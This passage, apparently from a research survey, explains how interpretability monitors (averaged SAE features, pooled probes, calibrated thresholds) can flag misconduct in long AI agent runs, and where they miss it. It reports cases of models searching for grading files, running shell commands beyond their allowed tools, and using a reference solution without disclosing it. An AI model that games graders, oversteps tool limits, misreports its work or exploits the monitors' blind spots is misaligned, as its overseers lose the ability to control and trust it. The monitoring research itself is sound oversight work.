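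The result also depends on how researchers question the judge. They often write the first words of the judge's answer for it, a technique called prefill, so that the answer comes in the right format. With prefill, Sonnet's preference for the turn-averaged list fell to 49.1% of comparisons, which is no better than chance, while that of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, rose from 62.7% to 82.7%. Der and colleagues conclude that Sonnet with prefill is not a reliable judge for this task. Their comparison of judges also gives 83.1% for the setting they used to get the main result of 87.9%, and they don't explain the difference.

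As a check that needs no judge, they used a model that turns texts into vectors to measure how similar the feature labels were to the entries in each summary. The turn-averaged list again came first, but the scores were close, at 0.663 compared with 0.647 for summed per-token features and 0.617 for the maximum. The labels may account for part of the lead. Claude read whole turns to label turn-averaged features, but it labeled per-token features from texts with individual tokens marked, which probably made those labels narrower. It is fairly safe to conclude that turn-averaged features describe a chat turn more completely, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

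Neither test measured whether a list would reveal misconduct. An agent might be dishonest about one test result in a turn that matches a summary under 23 headings, and the more complete list could be the one that omits the dishonesty. The matching test was also easier than an audit would be. Its nine wrong answers were random turns from other chats, mostly on other subjects. Many turns in an agent run concern the same program and use the same tools, so turn-averaged features would probably distinguish them less well.

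### Turn-level features for named behaviours

Auditors can rank turn-averaged features with contrastive prompts, as they can per-token features. Der and colleagues had Qwen answer questions under opposite instructions, for example to cause harm or to protect people's wellbeing. For each feature, they divided its mean value on the first set of answers by its mean on the second. The top ten features for harm included ones for playing evil characters and for giving instructions to injure people. The per-token SAE produced a similar list, and they didn't measure which was better.

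Some highly ranked features did not fit the instruction. When the instruction was to make up facts confidently, the top turn-averaged feature was for an assistant declining to predict the future, which is nearly the opposite behaviour, and the fifth was for historical and political explanations. An auditor who picked the top feature without reading examples would have searched for the wrong behaviour.

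Some of the relevant features were also very common. One labelled "Jailbroken personas providing harmful, dangerous, or offensive content" appeared in the top ten for harm, made-up facts and flattery. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules.) It was active in 18.2% of held-out turns, compared with about 0.4% for the average feature. At that rate, it would flag 364,000 of the 2 million turns in the invented collection. Auditors therefore need to flag a turn only when such a feature's activation is above a threshold, as they do with per-token features.

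### Brief events in long turns

Averaging weakens anything that happens on only a few tokens. If a direction has strength $s$ on $n$ tokens of a turn with $N$ tokens, and zero elsewhere, its strength in the average is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{n}{N}\,s$$

An event that takes up 20 tokens of a 2,000-token turn keeps 1% of its original strength. The technique works on spans of any length, and shorter spans preserve more of that strength but give the auditor more to read. The table shows this trade-off for an invented run of 200,000 tokens, in which the agent's misconduct takes up 20 tokens within one span.

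| Length of span | Spans per run | Feature values to read | Strength left in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 2,000 | 256,000 | 20% |
| 1,000 tokens (one turn) | 200 | 25,600 | 2% |
| 10,000 tokens | 20 | 2,560 | 0.2% |
| The whole run | 1 | 128 | 0.01% |

A weak signal can still be detectable if the background is weak too. Suppose the direction's value on ordinary tokens varies randomly around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the event has a strength of $10\sigma$. In the 2,000-token turn, the event adds $0.1\sigma$ to the average. If the values on different tokens are independent, most of their variation cancels out, and the average has a standard deviation of only $\sigma/\sqrt{2000}$, or about $0.022\sigma$. The event's contribution would then be about 4.5 times that standard deviation.

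In practice, tokens in the same text are far from independent. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation. A turn about computer security, for instance, may have a raised value for an "attack" feature throughout, and averaging doesn't remove that. If the typical level varies between turns with a standard deviation of $0.2\sigma$, the event raises the average by only half that much, and the turn wouldn't stand out from ordinary ones. The maximum would still be $10\sigma$, compared with about $3.4\sigma$ for the highest of 2,000 ordinary values if these follow a bell curve. But real features can have much higher peaks on harmless text, so maximum pooling also produces false alarms.

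Dilution can be serious in practice. The averaging probe of Kramár and colleagues missed nearly every attack in very long inputs. Averaging has the same effect on an SAE, though most turns are much shorter than those inputs. The weakened direction must also compete with every other property of the turn for one of the SAE's roughly 128 places.

Averaging also gives every token the same weight, although models don't spread information evenly across tokens. Der and colleagues cite earlier research that found the activation at a full stop contains a summary of the preceding sentence, and that information about a name collects at its last token. An average could dilute these activations with many less useful ones. The researchers left this question to future work.

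A partial answer is to learn turn-level and token-level features together. Der and colleagues' nested SAE splits the dictionary in half. The first half has to reconstruct the average of the turn, while the whole dictionary has to reconstruct each token:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} \lVert \hat{x}_t - x_t \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert \hat{x}_{\text{first half}} - \bar{x} \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_t$ is the reconstruction of token $t$, $\hat{x}_{\text{first half}}$ is the reconstruction of the average from the first half alone, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to the average. The researchers tried five values and chose $\alpha = 1$. They also built a "decoupled" version from two SAEs, one for the average and another for the tokens' differences from it.

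| SAE | Error on averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 9.7% | 179.9% |
| Per-token | 35.5% | 16.2% |
| Nested | 11.6% | 16.7% |
| Decoupled | 12.8% | 21.2% |

The nested SAE reconstructs single tokens and turn averages almost as well as the specialised SAEs, and its list for the digit puzzle also included a feature for wrong answers. But its lists were the least complete in the judge's comparisons. About 99% of the features with the largest totals came from the half for averages, so the list was effectively that of a turn-averaged SAE with half as many features. The evaluation also fed it single tokens instead of averages. The nested SAE seems more useful for moving between turns and tokens than for describing a turn. For example, an auditor could use it to compare turns and then find the tokens responsible. Turn-level features also make it practical to trace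 how earlier turns influenced later ones, because the diagrams are much smaller than token-level ones.

It makes sense for an audit to keep both kinds of score. The turn-averaged list shows what the agent was doing in general, and the maximum of each candidate feature records brief events. Computing the maximum requires the per-token values, so the auditor has to do it during the run or the replay, before discarding the individual activations.

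### From chats to agent runs

Der and colleagues did not test their SAE on agent runs. Their closest test used documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens from LongBench v2, a benchmark for long texts. They averaged each document as if it were one turn, about 150 times longer than the average turn in training. For an investment document of 26,920 tokens, the turn-averaged SAE had a feature for macroeconomics that the per-token list lacked. For a 30,023-token paper on drawing grass in computer graphics, it had features for computer graphics and AI research, both missing from the per-token list.

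The researchers selected these two documents by hand from a pool of about 50, yet *Circuits Updates* states without qualification that the improvement extends to turns of this length. The examples also show only that the SAE can recognise a document's subject, which is spread over most of its tokens. A few dishonest sentences in a long agent turn would be much harder to detect.

The variety of text in an agent run may cause more trouble than the run's length. Der and colleagues found that SAEs trained only on chatbot turns were 1.5 to 3 times worse at reconstructing what users wrote. At the latest of the four layers they tested, the error was 27% on user turns and 9% on chatbot turns. Adding user turns to the training reduced the error on user turns to 10% and left the error on chatbot turns unchanged. Agent runs also contain error messages, web pages and long files, which differ from chatbot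 turns at least as much as users' questions do. An auditor should therefore measure the reconstruction error separately for reasoning, tool calls and tool output, and retrain the SAE on agent runs if one error is much higher than the others.

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that an SAE trained on ordinary text will have the right features. It studied web agents that sometimes tried to use page elements, such as buttons, that didn't exist. The researchers applied a per-token SAE with 131,072 features to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model Der and colleagues also used, and recorded the features at the point where the agent began to name an element. They then compared cases where the element was real with cases where the agent had invented it. The ten features that differed most mostly made unrelated words more likely and gave no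 understandable explanation of the failure.

The researchers think this suggests that SAEs trained on text can lack features that emerge when a model acts as an agent. The evidence is limited, because they examined one position at one layer and interpreted each feature only by the words it made more likely. A feature that tracks whether an element exists might not favour any particular word. Even so, a turn-averaged SAE trained on chats could also lack features that emerge in agents.

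### Methods that use the order of tokens

The average of a turn's activations doesn't depend on their order. Three other methods use the order, so they can show when something in the turn changed.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the idea that meaning usually changes slowly through a text, while grammar changes with every word. Their SAE reserves 20% of its features for meaning and trains them to be similar on neighbouring tokens. If $z_t^{(i)}$ stands for these features at token $t$ of passage $i$, and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how similar two sets of features are, the main part of the extra training term is

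$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)})\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)})\big)}$$

for a batch of $N$ passages. The term is small when a token's features resemble those of the token before it more than they resemble features from other passages. Comparing passages is necessary because the SAE could otherwise make neighbouring tokens similar by giving every text the same features.

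Bhalla and colleagues tested this by joining a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article about *Animal Farm* and a maths question into one text. The strongest features switched on and off near the boundaries between these passages, so an auditor could use them to find where an agent changed from one activity to another. However, some features stayed active in later passages where they no longer fitted the subject. A feature that is active late in a run may reflect something the agent did or read much earlier.

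The smoother features lose little accuracy. On Gemma-2-2B, the Temporal SAE accounted for 75% of the variance in the activations, compared with 75% and 76% for two ordinary designs. The largest jumps in its meaning features were on average a third smaller than those in the matching part of one of those designs. But a Temporal SAE still gives about 20 features per token, so it doesn't shorten the record by itself. Der and colleagues also question its main assumption, because they often see concept features fire at scattered positions instead of on neighbouring tokens. They did not compare the two kinds of SAE directly.

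Lubana and colleagues split each activation into a part their network can predict from earlier tokens and a new part it can't. Only the new part has to be sparse. The predictable part had a similarity of 0.75 to the slow changes in the activations, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for ordinary SAEs. In 50 short stories written by GPT-5, the predictable part was much more similar between tokens from the same event than between those from different events. In chats, it separated the user's words from the assistant's.

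An auditor could use this to divide a long turn into events and average each one separately, which would reduce the dilution. But the predictable part isn't sparse, so it doesn't give a short list of features to read. The method worked best in the middle layers. At a layer about 81% of the way through a Llama model, the predictable part no longer accounted for most of the signal.

The most recent of the three designs lets each feature have its own memory. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, first showed that after an ordinary SAE feature fires, later activations continue to point partly in its direction, for much longer with some features than with others. A brief event may therefore leave a longer trace than its own tokens, which would make dilution less severe than the simple calculation suggests. Their SAE models this by giving feature $j$ a running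 state:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)} + (1 - \lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)}$$

Here $a_j^{(t)}$ is the feature's activity on the current token, and $\lambda_j$ is the share of its old state that the feature keeps. The SAE learns $\lambda_j$, and the learned values make the old state fade quickly for most features and slowly for a few.

Slow features have the same problem as averages. If a feature with $\lambda_j = 0.9$ fires at full strength for 20 tokens, its state reaches 88% of full strength but has almost vanished 100 tokens later. With $\lambda_j = 0.999$, the highest value the design allows, the state reaches only 2%, but more than a third of that remains after 1,000 tokens. Unlike a turn average, this design doesn't require the auditor to choose the length of the span in advance, because different features retain past activity for different lengths of time.

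Luo and colleagues applied this to monitoring for prompt injection. They report that slow features kept the injection detectable over long contexts, and that changing these features changed the monitor's verdict. This test is closer to an agent audit than anything in the turn-averaging study, although they trained the SAEs on ordinary documents in sequences of only 256 tokens. An injection could also influence everything the agent does afterwards, so the result doesn't show that slow features would keep a single bad action detectable if it had no later effects.

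## Searching long runs for suspicious segments

Candidate features and probes give a score for every token, but the auditor needs a list of segments ranked by how suspicious they are. How the auditor combines the token scores affects which kinds of misconduct rank highest. A run of 200,000 tokens also has far more chances than a short chat to produce a high score by accident.

### From token scores to a ranked list

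The auditor first separates the tokens the agent wrote from those it only read, then pools the scores within each turn and compares the result with ordinary turns of the same kind. The auditor then ranks the turns by how unusual they are. Adjacent high-scoring turns can form one segment, and including the tool output just before them helps. Limiting the number of segments per run prevents one harmless run about computer security from filling the list.

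Taking the maximum or the mean is the simplest way to pool. A rolling window is a compromise between them. It averages the scores $s_j$ over every stretch of $w$ tokens and keeps the highest average:

$$\text{score} = \max_t \; \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} s_j$$

Another version keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, and uses its highest value. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues proposed this for long inputs, with half the weight on the current token. The last four tokens then have 94% of the weight, so older tokens have little effect on the average.

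The next table compares these methods on invented runs of 200,000 tokens. Ordinary token scores vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A brief act adds 10 to the scores of 20 tokens. A lasting disposition adds 0.5 to every token's score, as might happen if the agent believed throughout that it was in a test. A gradual drift adds an amount that grows steadily from 0 to 1 over the run, as might happen if the agent cut more and more corners.

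| Run | Maximum | Highest average of 10 tokens | Mean | Second half minus first half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.5 | 1.4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Brief act | 12 | 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lasting disposition | 5.0 | 1.9 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Gradual drift | 5.2 | 2.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The brief act shows up in the maximum but not in the mean. The lasting disposition shows up in the mean, but its maximum is only 5.0, which about 6% of ordinary runs would reach by chance. Comparing the two halves of the run distinguishes the disposition from the drift, which the mean can't do. The rolling window also reduces the effect of stray tokens. A single harmless token with a score of 10 would raise the maximum over individual tokens to 10, but it would add only 1 to the average of its window.

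In learned attention pooling, the probe learns which tokens should count most. If $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$, its simplest form is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j e^{q \cdot x_j}\,(v \cdot x_j)}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot x_j}}$$

Here $v$ is a learned direction that gives each token's score, and $q$ is another that sets its weight. This can work very well on inputs like those in training, but the total weight is fixed, so suspicious tokens get a smaller share of it as the number of ordinary tokens grows. If 20 suspicious tokens each have 148 times the weight of an ordinary token ($e^5$), together they get 75% of the total in a 1,000-token input and 1.5% in a 200,000-token run.

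### Probes trained on short inputs

Kramár and colleagues' tests of cyberattack probes show how much these differences matter. The long attacks were mostly code, with the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last code repository. The researchers trained all but one of the probes in the table without long inputs and set every threshold on short inputs.

| Pooling | False alarms, short inputs | False alarms, long inputs | Missed attacks, long inputs |
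|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Learned attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Learned attention, trained on long inputs too | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% |
| Highest running average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Sum of 20 maxima, each from a different learned score | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Rolling window of ten tokens, with attention inside it | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |

The mean and the attention probe missed most of the long attacks because the harmless code outweighed the request. These results contradict the paper's claim that attention probes give too many false alarms on long inputs. The probe that used 20 maxima caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long inputs. A version with fewer maxima flagged 7.76% of those harmless inputs, although some of the difference may be due to chance, since results for this design varied a lot between training attempts.

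The rolling-window probe avoids both problems. It normalizes attention weights within ten-token windows, so a longer input doesn't dilute them, and a single odd token has less influence. It did nearly as well as the attention probe trained on long inputs, without needing that extra training. It is probably the best default for detecting brief acts in a new audit.

These results are limited evidence about agents. Each attack was one continuous passage, so the test provides little evidence about acts spread over many turns. In conversations where the harmful intent developed gradually, the highest running average missed only 5.41% of attacks, but it flagged 75.41% of harmless conversations about security. The harmless long inputs were ordinary coding requests, and runs that involve legitimate security work would probably produce many more false alarms. The rolling-window probe flagged 6.71%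 of short, harmless questions about security, about ten times its rate on ordinary short inputs.

### Thresholds for long runs

The jump from 1% to 82% in the table is an extreme case of a general problem with maxima. If an ordinary token exceeds the threshold with probability $p$, and tokens are independent, the probability that a run of $N$ tokens has at least one such token is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p$ at one in a million, this flags 0.1% of ordinary runs of 1,000 tokens and 18% of ordinary runs of 200,000 tokens. In the invented collection, it would flag about 1,800 good runs, even though the threshold looked very strict on short texts.

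Tokens in a real run are correlated, which usually lowers this figure. For example, a feature for passwords may exceed the threshold on a dozen neighbouring tokens and then stay below it for the rest of the run. If high tokens come in bursts of ten, a run of 200,000 tokens averages 0.02 bursts instead of 0.2 separate high tokens, and the threshold flags about 2% of such runs. It flags 0.01% of runs of 1,000 tokens, so long runs are still about 200 times more likely to be flagged. When high tokens also concentrate in a few runs on one subject, the overall rate falls further, but the threshold flags almost all of those runs.

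The simplest remedy is to calibrate by length. The auditor takes ordinary runs of about 200,000 tokens, finds each run's maximum, and sets the threshold so that 1% of these maxima exceed it. This accounts for correlation because the calibration runs contain the same kinds of bursts. With a thousand runs, ten maxima exceed the threshold, which is enough for a rough estimate. If run lengths vary widely, the auditor can group runs by length and set a threshold for each group. Runs of similar length may still differ by task, so a threshold set on web research runs may be wrong for programming runs.

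Calibrating the threshold on single tokens instead would require much more caution. If tokens were independent, flagging 1% of runs this long would mean setting a threshold that only about one token in 20 million exceeds. A hundred calibration runs contain 20 million tokens, so the auditor would have roughly one example to set the threshold from.

Longer runs need higher thresholds, so some weaker events will go unnoticed. The loss is small if scores follow a bell curve. Lowering the false-alarm rate from one in a million to one in 20 million then raises the threshold from about 4.8 to 5.3 standard deviations. Real features have higher peaks than a bell curve predicts, so their thresholds may have to rise further.

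### Thresholds for many features

Scanning for more concepts has a similar effect. If 50 independent features each flag 1% of ordinary runs, the share that at least one of them flags is

$$1-0.99^{50} = 39.5\%$$

For the invented collection, that is about 3,950 good runs instead of 100. If the reader keeps 10% of them, as it did in the staged audit, nearly 400 good runs will reach close study instead of 10. Features for related concepts often fire on the same runs, which reduces the total. Depending on the overlap, the share of good runs flagged can be from 1% to 50%.

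To keep the overall rate at 1%, the auditor could divide it among the features and allow each to flag 0.02% of runs. But that is one run in 5,000, so even 5,000 calibration runs would put only one run above each threshold. Dividing the rate is also stricter than necessary when the features flag many of the same runs.

A joint threshold uses the calibration runs more efficiently. The auditor converts each feature's maximum into a common unit, such as its distance from that feature's ordinary median divided by its ordinary spread. Each run's score is the highest of its 50 converted values, and the auditor sets one threshold that 1% of calibration runs exceed. A run counts only once even if several features fire together, so overlap no longer makes the threshold too strict. With this unit, a feature with occasional extreme values can still cause most of the flags. Using each feature's rank would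 avoid this, but with 500 calibration runs, up to 50 could tie for first place, each ranking highest on a different feature.

The auditor can also require two features to be high in the same turn. If two independent features each flag 1% of ordinary turns, both will flag only 0.01% of them. But the auditor has to choose the pair in advance, because if any two of the 50 features count, about 9% of ordinary turns will qualify. The search will also miss misconduct that activates only one feature of the chosen pair.

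### How Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview's training

To monitor the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers periodically sampled transcripts from post-training, the stage that follows initial training on large amounts of text. For each transcript, they computed the maximum activation of each feature they had chosen with contrastive pairs or noticed in earlier investigations. They flagged the transcript if a feature's maximum was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set.

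A Claude-based system then grouped the flagged transcripts into clusters. It removed clusters where the feature had activated for an uninteresting reason, such as the model only reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character mentioned it. Anthropic filtered the remaining clusters for notable or concerning behaviour, and people reviewed the worst ones.

Each feature is designed to flag about 1% of transcripts that resemble the calibration set, whether or not any of them are bad, so the later steps have to remove most of the false alarms. Clustering makes this quick because one decision can dismiss hundreds of similar transcripts, but that decision can also dismiss a rare bad one. For example, if an agent reads an article about hiding files and then hides a file, its transcript could end up in a cluster about reading.

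Anthropic published three examples of what the search found. In one, Mythos Preview looked through the file system for anything related to how its task was scored, and a feature for "strategic manipulation" became active. The model eventually found files that specified the grading criteria.

In another case, the agent had to complete a task in a web browser and concluded that its tools were not enough. It opened the computer's application finder and used it to run shell commands, which let it do things those tools did not. Features for "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" were active as it considered and carried out this plan.

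In the last example, Anthropic asked the model to delete files but, because of a bug, had not given it the deletion tool, so the model emptied the files instead. While the model was considering this, a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The solution was valid, but Anthropic was concerned that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions it represented as moral.

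The actions in all three examples were visible in the transcripts, so a language-model reader might have found them too. The features helped pick these actions out of a large collection, and in the last example they flagged a possible problem with an action that looked like a reasonable workaround. Anthropic says there were many more examples, but it published no recall or precision for the search.

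Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the search revealed, but it never used the feature activations directly as a training signal. This matters for later audits because a model trained to keep those activations low might learn to avoid the features without changing its behaviour.

### What changed for later Claude models

The May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes the same use of maxima and the 99th percentile. Anthropic reports that searching with features for distress found transcripts in which the model repeatedly switched between answers, and that searching with features for cheating and evaluation awareness found cases where it wrote code for a narrow test instead of the behaviour the task specified. Anthropic also added an investigator agent, which used interpretability tools to study transcripts already flagged as concerning rather than to search for new ones.

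In a separate experiment on Opus 4.8, Anthropic searched without choosing features. It took tens of thousands of training episodes, picked 50 random tokens from the model's turns in each, and used an activation verbalizer to describe the activations at those tokens in words. Claude then judged whether each description showed reasoning about a grader. In about 5% of episodes, Claude found such reasoning although the prompt hadn't mentioned grading and the model had written nothing about it. Anthropic does not fully trust the classifiers or the rates they produced, and says the true figure could be higher because it sampled so few tokens.

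Sampling random tokens is a reasonable way to find a lasting disposition, but it works badly for brief acts. If a state is present on 5% of the agent's tokens, a random sample of 50 of them will include it at least once 92% of the time. In a hypothetical run of 200,000 tokens, half of them written by the agent, a sample of the same size has about a 1% chance of hitting any part of a 20-token act.

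Anthropic ran trained probes on every transcript during most of Claude Mythos 5's post-training (system card, June 2026), so sampling could not miss a bad transcript from that period. A Claude-based system still clustered and filtered the highest-scoring transcripts, and people reviewed the most concerning cases.

A probe for "feeling bored" flagged one of the cases. Mythos 5 was working on a programming task, and the project's history contained the finished reference solution. The task didn't forbid looking at it. The model recognised that it was being graded, used the solution, and didn't mention this in its final report. A wide range of probes may help to find misconduct nobody expected, but one case is weak evidence. If 50 irrelevant probes each flagged 1% of transcripts independently, any given case of reward hacking would have a 39.5% chance of being flagged by at least one of them.

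### Searching one run from coarse to fine

Once a run is flagged, the auditor still has to find the suspicious segment. A coarse-to-fine search first uses the run's 25,600 turn-level values (200 turns with 128 values each) to choose the five most suspicious turns. It then examines the 640,000 token-level values in those turns (5 turns × 1,000 tokens × 128 values). The total is 665,600 values, or 2.6% of the 25.6 million token-level values in the full run.

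Most of that saving is in reading time, not computation. A person would still need about 178 hours to read 640,000 values at one second each. The auditor can reduce this by reading only the values of candidate features at tokens where they are unusually high, or by giving the values to a language model.

The search works well when the misconduct dominates a turn. If the agent spends most of a turn justifying a test it never ran, the turn should rank high, and the token-level values can show which sentences are responsible. It works less well for these invented episodes:

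| Episode | What the search does |
|---|---|
| One 20-token command deletes a log in an otherwise ordinary turn | The average keeps only 2% of the signal, so the turn may not be among the five |
| The agent hides a file in turn 40 and uses it in turn 120, and each step looks routine | Neither turn stands out |
| The agent cheats in eight turns | The search finds at most five of them, so the conduct looks more limited than it was |
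| The agent becomes slightly less careful in every turn | No turn differs much from its neighbours |

Keeping token-level maxima from the original scan solves the first of these problems. For 50 candidate features, this adds 10,000 values per run, and the total is still only 2.6% of the full count. The auditor can then choose some turns by their averages and others by their maxima. Choosing a variable number of turns per run would help with the agent that cheated eight times. The hidden file is harder to find because the evidence lies in the connection between two turns. A language model that reads the whole transcript is more likely to notice that connection.

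Searching every run would also be wasteful, because five turns from each of the 10,000 runs add up to 50,000 turns, nearly all of them harmless. In the staged audit, the scan flags 108 runs, and five turns from each add up to only 540.

### Reading only before tool calls

Agents do most of their damage through tools, so an auditor can look at the points just before an agent acts instead of choosing segments by score. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, tested this on GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. They averaged each model's activations over the last 32 tokens before it would act and converted the averages into SAE features at several layers. They then trained probes on these features to predict whether the task required a tool at that point and whether the next tool call carried low, medium or high risk.

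If half of the turns in a hypothetical 200,000-token run belong to the agent, and each agent turn ends in a tool call, this method reads 3,200 tokens. It produces 12,800 feature values per layer, half as many as the turn-level search.

Some independent evidence supports looking at the end of the input. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) compared prompts asking a model to carry out an action with prompts asking it only to analyse the action. The researchers copied the activation at the last position before the output from the action prompts into the analysis prompts. At layer 24, this made the model start a tool call on every held-out analysis prompt. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found that probes predicted a model's decision to call a tool especially well from late layers and tokens near the end, although much of the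 information was also available elsewhere. Both results concern whether a model decides to use a tool, not whether it decides to misuse one.

| Test by Tatsat and Shater | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about whether the task needed a tool | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Correct about the level of risk | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Result of always answering "low risk" | 88.8% | 86.7% |
| High-risk calls the probe labelled as high-risk | 49 of 69 | 61 of 89 |
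| Other calls it labelled as high-risk | 20 of 918 | 30 of 915 |

Always answering "low risk" would be almost as accurate as the risk probe because most calls were low-risk, so the last two rows are more informative than accuracy. The probes caught about 70% of high-risk calls and wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of the others. If errors were independent, even a 2.2% false-positive rate would lead to at least one false flag in 89% of runs with 100 tool calls.

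High-risk calls are also not necessarily misconduct. The researchers labeled calls by keyword, and the high-risk group included logging in and sending messages, which users often ask agents to do. Several of the strongest features concerned passwords and accounts. The probe could help an auditor find consequential actions, but a list of tool names might do this too, without using activations.

The tool-need probe might be more useful for finding omissions, such as an agent that skips a check. In a replay of GPT-OSS runs, the model failed to call a tool at 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three quarters of those failures. But in the main test, the probe recognised about the same share of all steps that needed a tool, and it wrongly flagged 23% of steps that didn't. It seems to detect what the task requires, without showing whether the agent knowingly left something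 out. On the held-out data, probes on raw activations predicted better than probes on SAE features, but Tatsat and Shater kept the SAE because people can inspect its features.

Reading at these points misses any misconduct that doesn't involve a tool, such as a false final report. It can also miss a harmful detail the agent chooses while writing the call, such as which folder to delete. The last tokens before a final report and the tokens inside high-impact calls are therefore worth searching too.

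### Looking for trends

A rise in a score over time may be more informative than its highest value. Wilhelm and Kao (2026) tested this in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* with agents that reasoned before every action. One environment was a text game based on household tasks, to which they added ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to be finished. They finetuned the agents on harmless examples, examples of reward hacking, or mixtures of the two.

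For each step, a classifier on SAE features gave every reasoning token a reward-hacking score. The researchers also recorded entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. They summarised each signal by its mean, final value, mean over the last 20% of tokens, change from early to late tokens, and slope over the last 20%. A simple classifier used these summaries, sometimes with information about the agent's situation, to predict whether the next action would be bad in general or an explicit exploit. The table shows results for agents based on Qwen.

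| Next action | Information used | AUROC | Share caught by flagging 20% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad in general | Reward-hacking score | 0.565 | 19.7% |
| Bad in general | Entropy | 0.601 | 25.7% |
| Bad in general | All internal signals and situation | 0.667 | 30.6% |
| Explicit exploit | Reward-hacking score | 0.769 | 67.9% |
| Explicit exploit | Reward-hacking score and entropy | 0.744 | 61.4% |
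| Explicit exploit | All internal signals and situation | 0.756 | 60.3% |

For bad actions in general, flagging steps by the reward-hacking score was no better than flagging them at random, since the 20% of steps with the highest scores contained 19.7% of the bad actions. The score was much better at predicting exploits. Wilhelm and Kao conclude that entropy and context improve the prediction, and their preferred measure, which averages precision over all thresholds, does rise when they add entropy. But an auditor who could check only the top 20% of steps would have found slightly more exploits with the reward-hacking score alone (67.9%, compared with 61.4%), a difference of about 12 of the 184 exploits. Exploits made up about 2.5% of all steps, so even in the best result in the table, only about 8.5% of the flagged steps were exploits.

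The Qwen agent trained only on reward hacking had the highest average score, but the one trained on an equal mixture exploited the game more often, in 45% of its actions. A feature can therefore show that an agent is inclined to cheat without showing when it will. Auditors can improve the ranking by also recording whether the agent had an opportunity to cheat, such as permission to edit the tests used to grade its work.

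The trends in this experiment cover the reasoning within one step, so they don't show whether an agent's conduct drifts over a long run. To look for that, an auditor can fit a line through the pooled scores of successive turns. If $y_k$ is the score of turn $k$, the slope is

$$b = \frac{\sum_k (k-\bar{k})(y_k-\bar{y})}{\sum_k (k-\bar{k})^2}$$

where $\bar{k}$ and $\bar{y}$ are averages. Imagine that a feature's score rises from 1 to 2 over the agent's 100 turns, while random variation between turns has a standard deviation of 0.5. The last turn is only two standard deviations above the first, which wouldn't be remarkable in a long run. But the slope is nearly six times its standard error, so the rise as a whole is very unlikely to be chance if the turns vary independently.

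Ordinary runs also have trends, because an agent often plans first, then writes code, runs tests and reports the result. A feature for testing will therefore rise in most of these runs. The auditor should compare each slope with those of ordinary runs on similar tasks, and fit separate lines for planning, coding and testing turns when there are enough turns of each type.

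## Examining a flagged segment closely

A flag shows that a candidate feature fired on certain tokens, but not why. In the staged audit of the invented collection, 17 runs reach close study, and about 10 of them are harmless. The auditor therefore needs methods that can clear a run as well as confirm misconduct.

### The order of work

Suppose the scan flagged turn 150 of a run because the feature for passing a check without doing the work was unusually active. In that turn, the agent rewrote a failing test, and it later reported that all tests passed. The agent may have cheated knowingly, but it may also have believed the test was wrong, or the user may have asked for a temporary fix 100 turns earlier.

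The auditor reads the text first because this can confirm or rule out the last possibility in minutes. They check what the user allowed, what the agent had just read, what it reported afterwards, and whether the feature fired on the agent's words or on tool output.

The auditor then lists the other features active in the segment and compares them with those in ordinary turns where an agent edits a test. The auditor also checks when each feature becomes active, because one that becomes active only after the edit can't have caused it. Next, the auditor gets verbal descriptions of the activations at several tokens, traces which earlier features contributed to the action, and changes the activations to see whether the action changes. The table shows what an auditor can conclude from each step.

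| Step | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the text | What the agent did and was allowed to do | Reasoning the agent didn't write down |
| Listing active features | The model represented something close to the label | Whether the label is right and the feature affected the action |
| Verbal descriptions at several tokens | A hypothesis about what the model represented | Whether the details are true |
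| Attribution graph | Which features probably contributed to an output | Whether changing those features would change the output |
| Steering | A direction can change the behaviour in this context | Whether the model normally uses the direction that way |
| Resampling | How likely the action was from a given point | Why the model took it |

### Describing activations in words

An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes one activation as input and writes a description of it. Verbalizers are hard to train because nobody has a list of correct descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, solve this by training the verbalizer together with a second model, the reconstructor, which learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They call the pair a natural language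 autoencoder.

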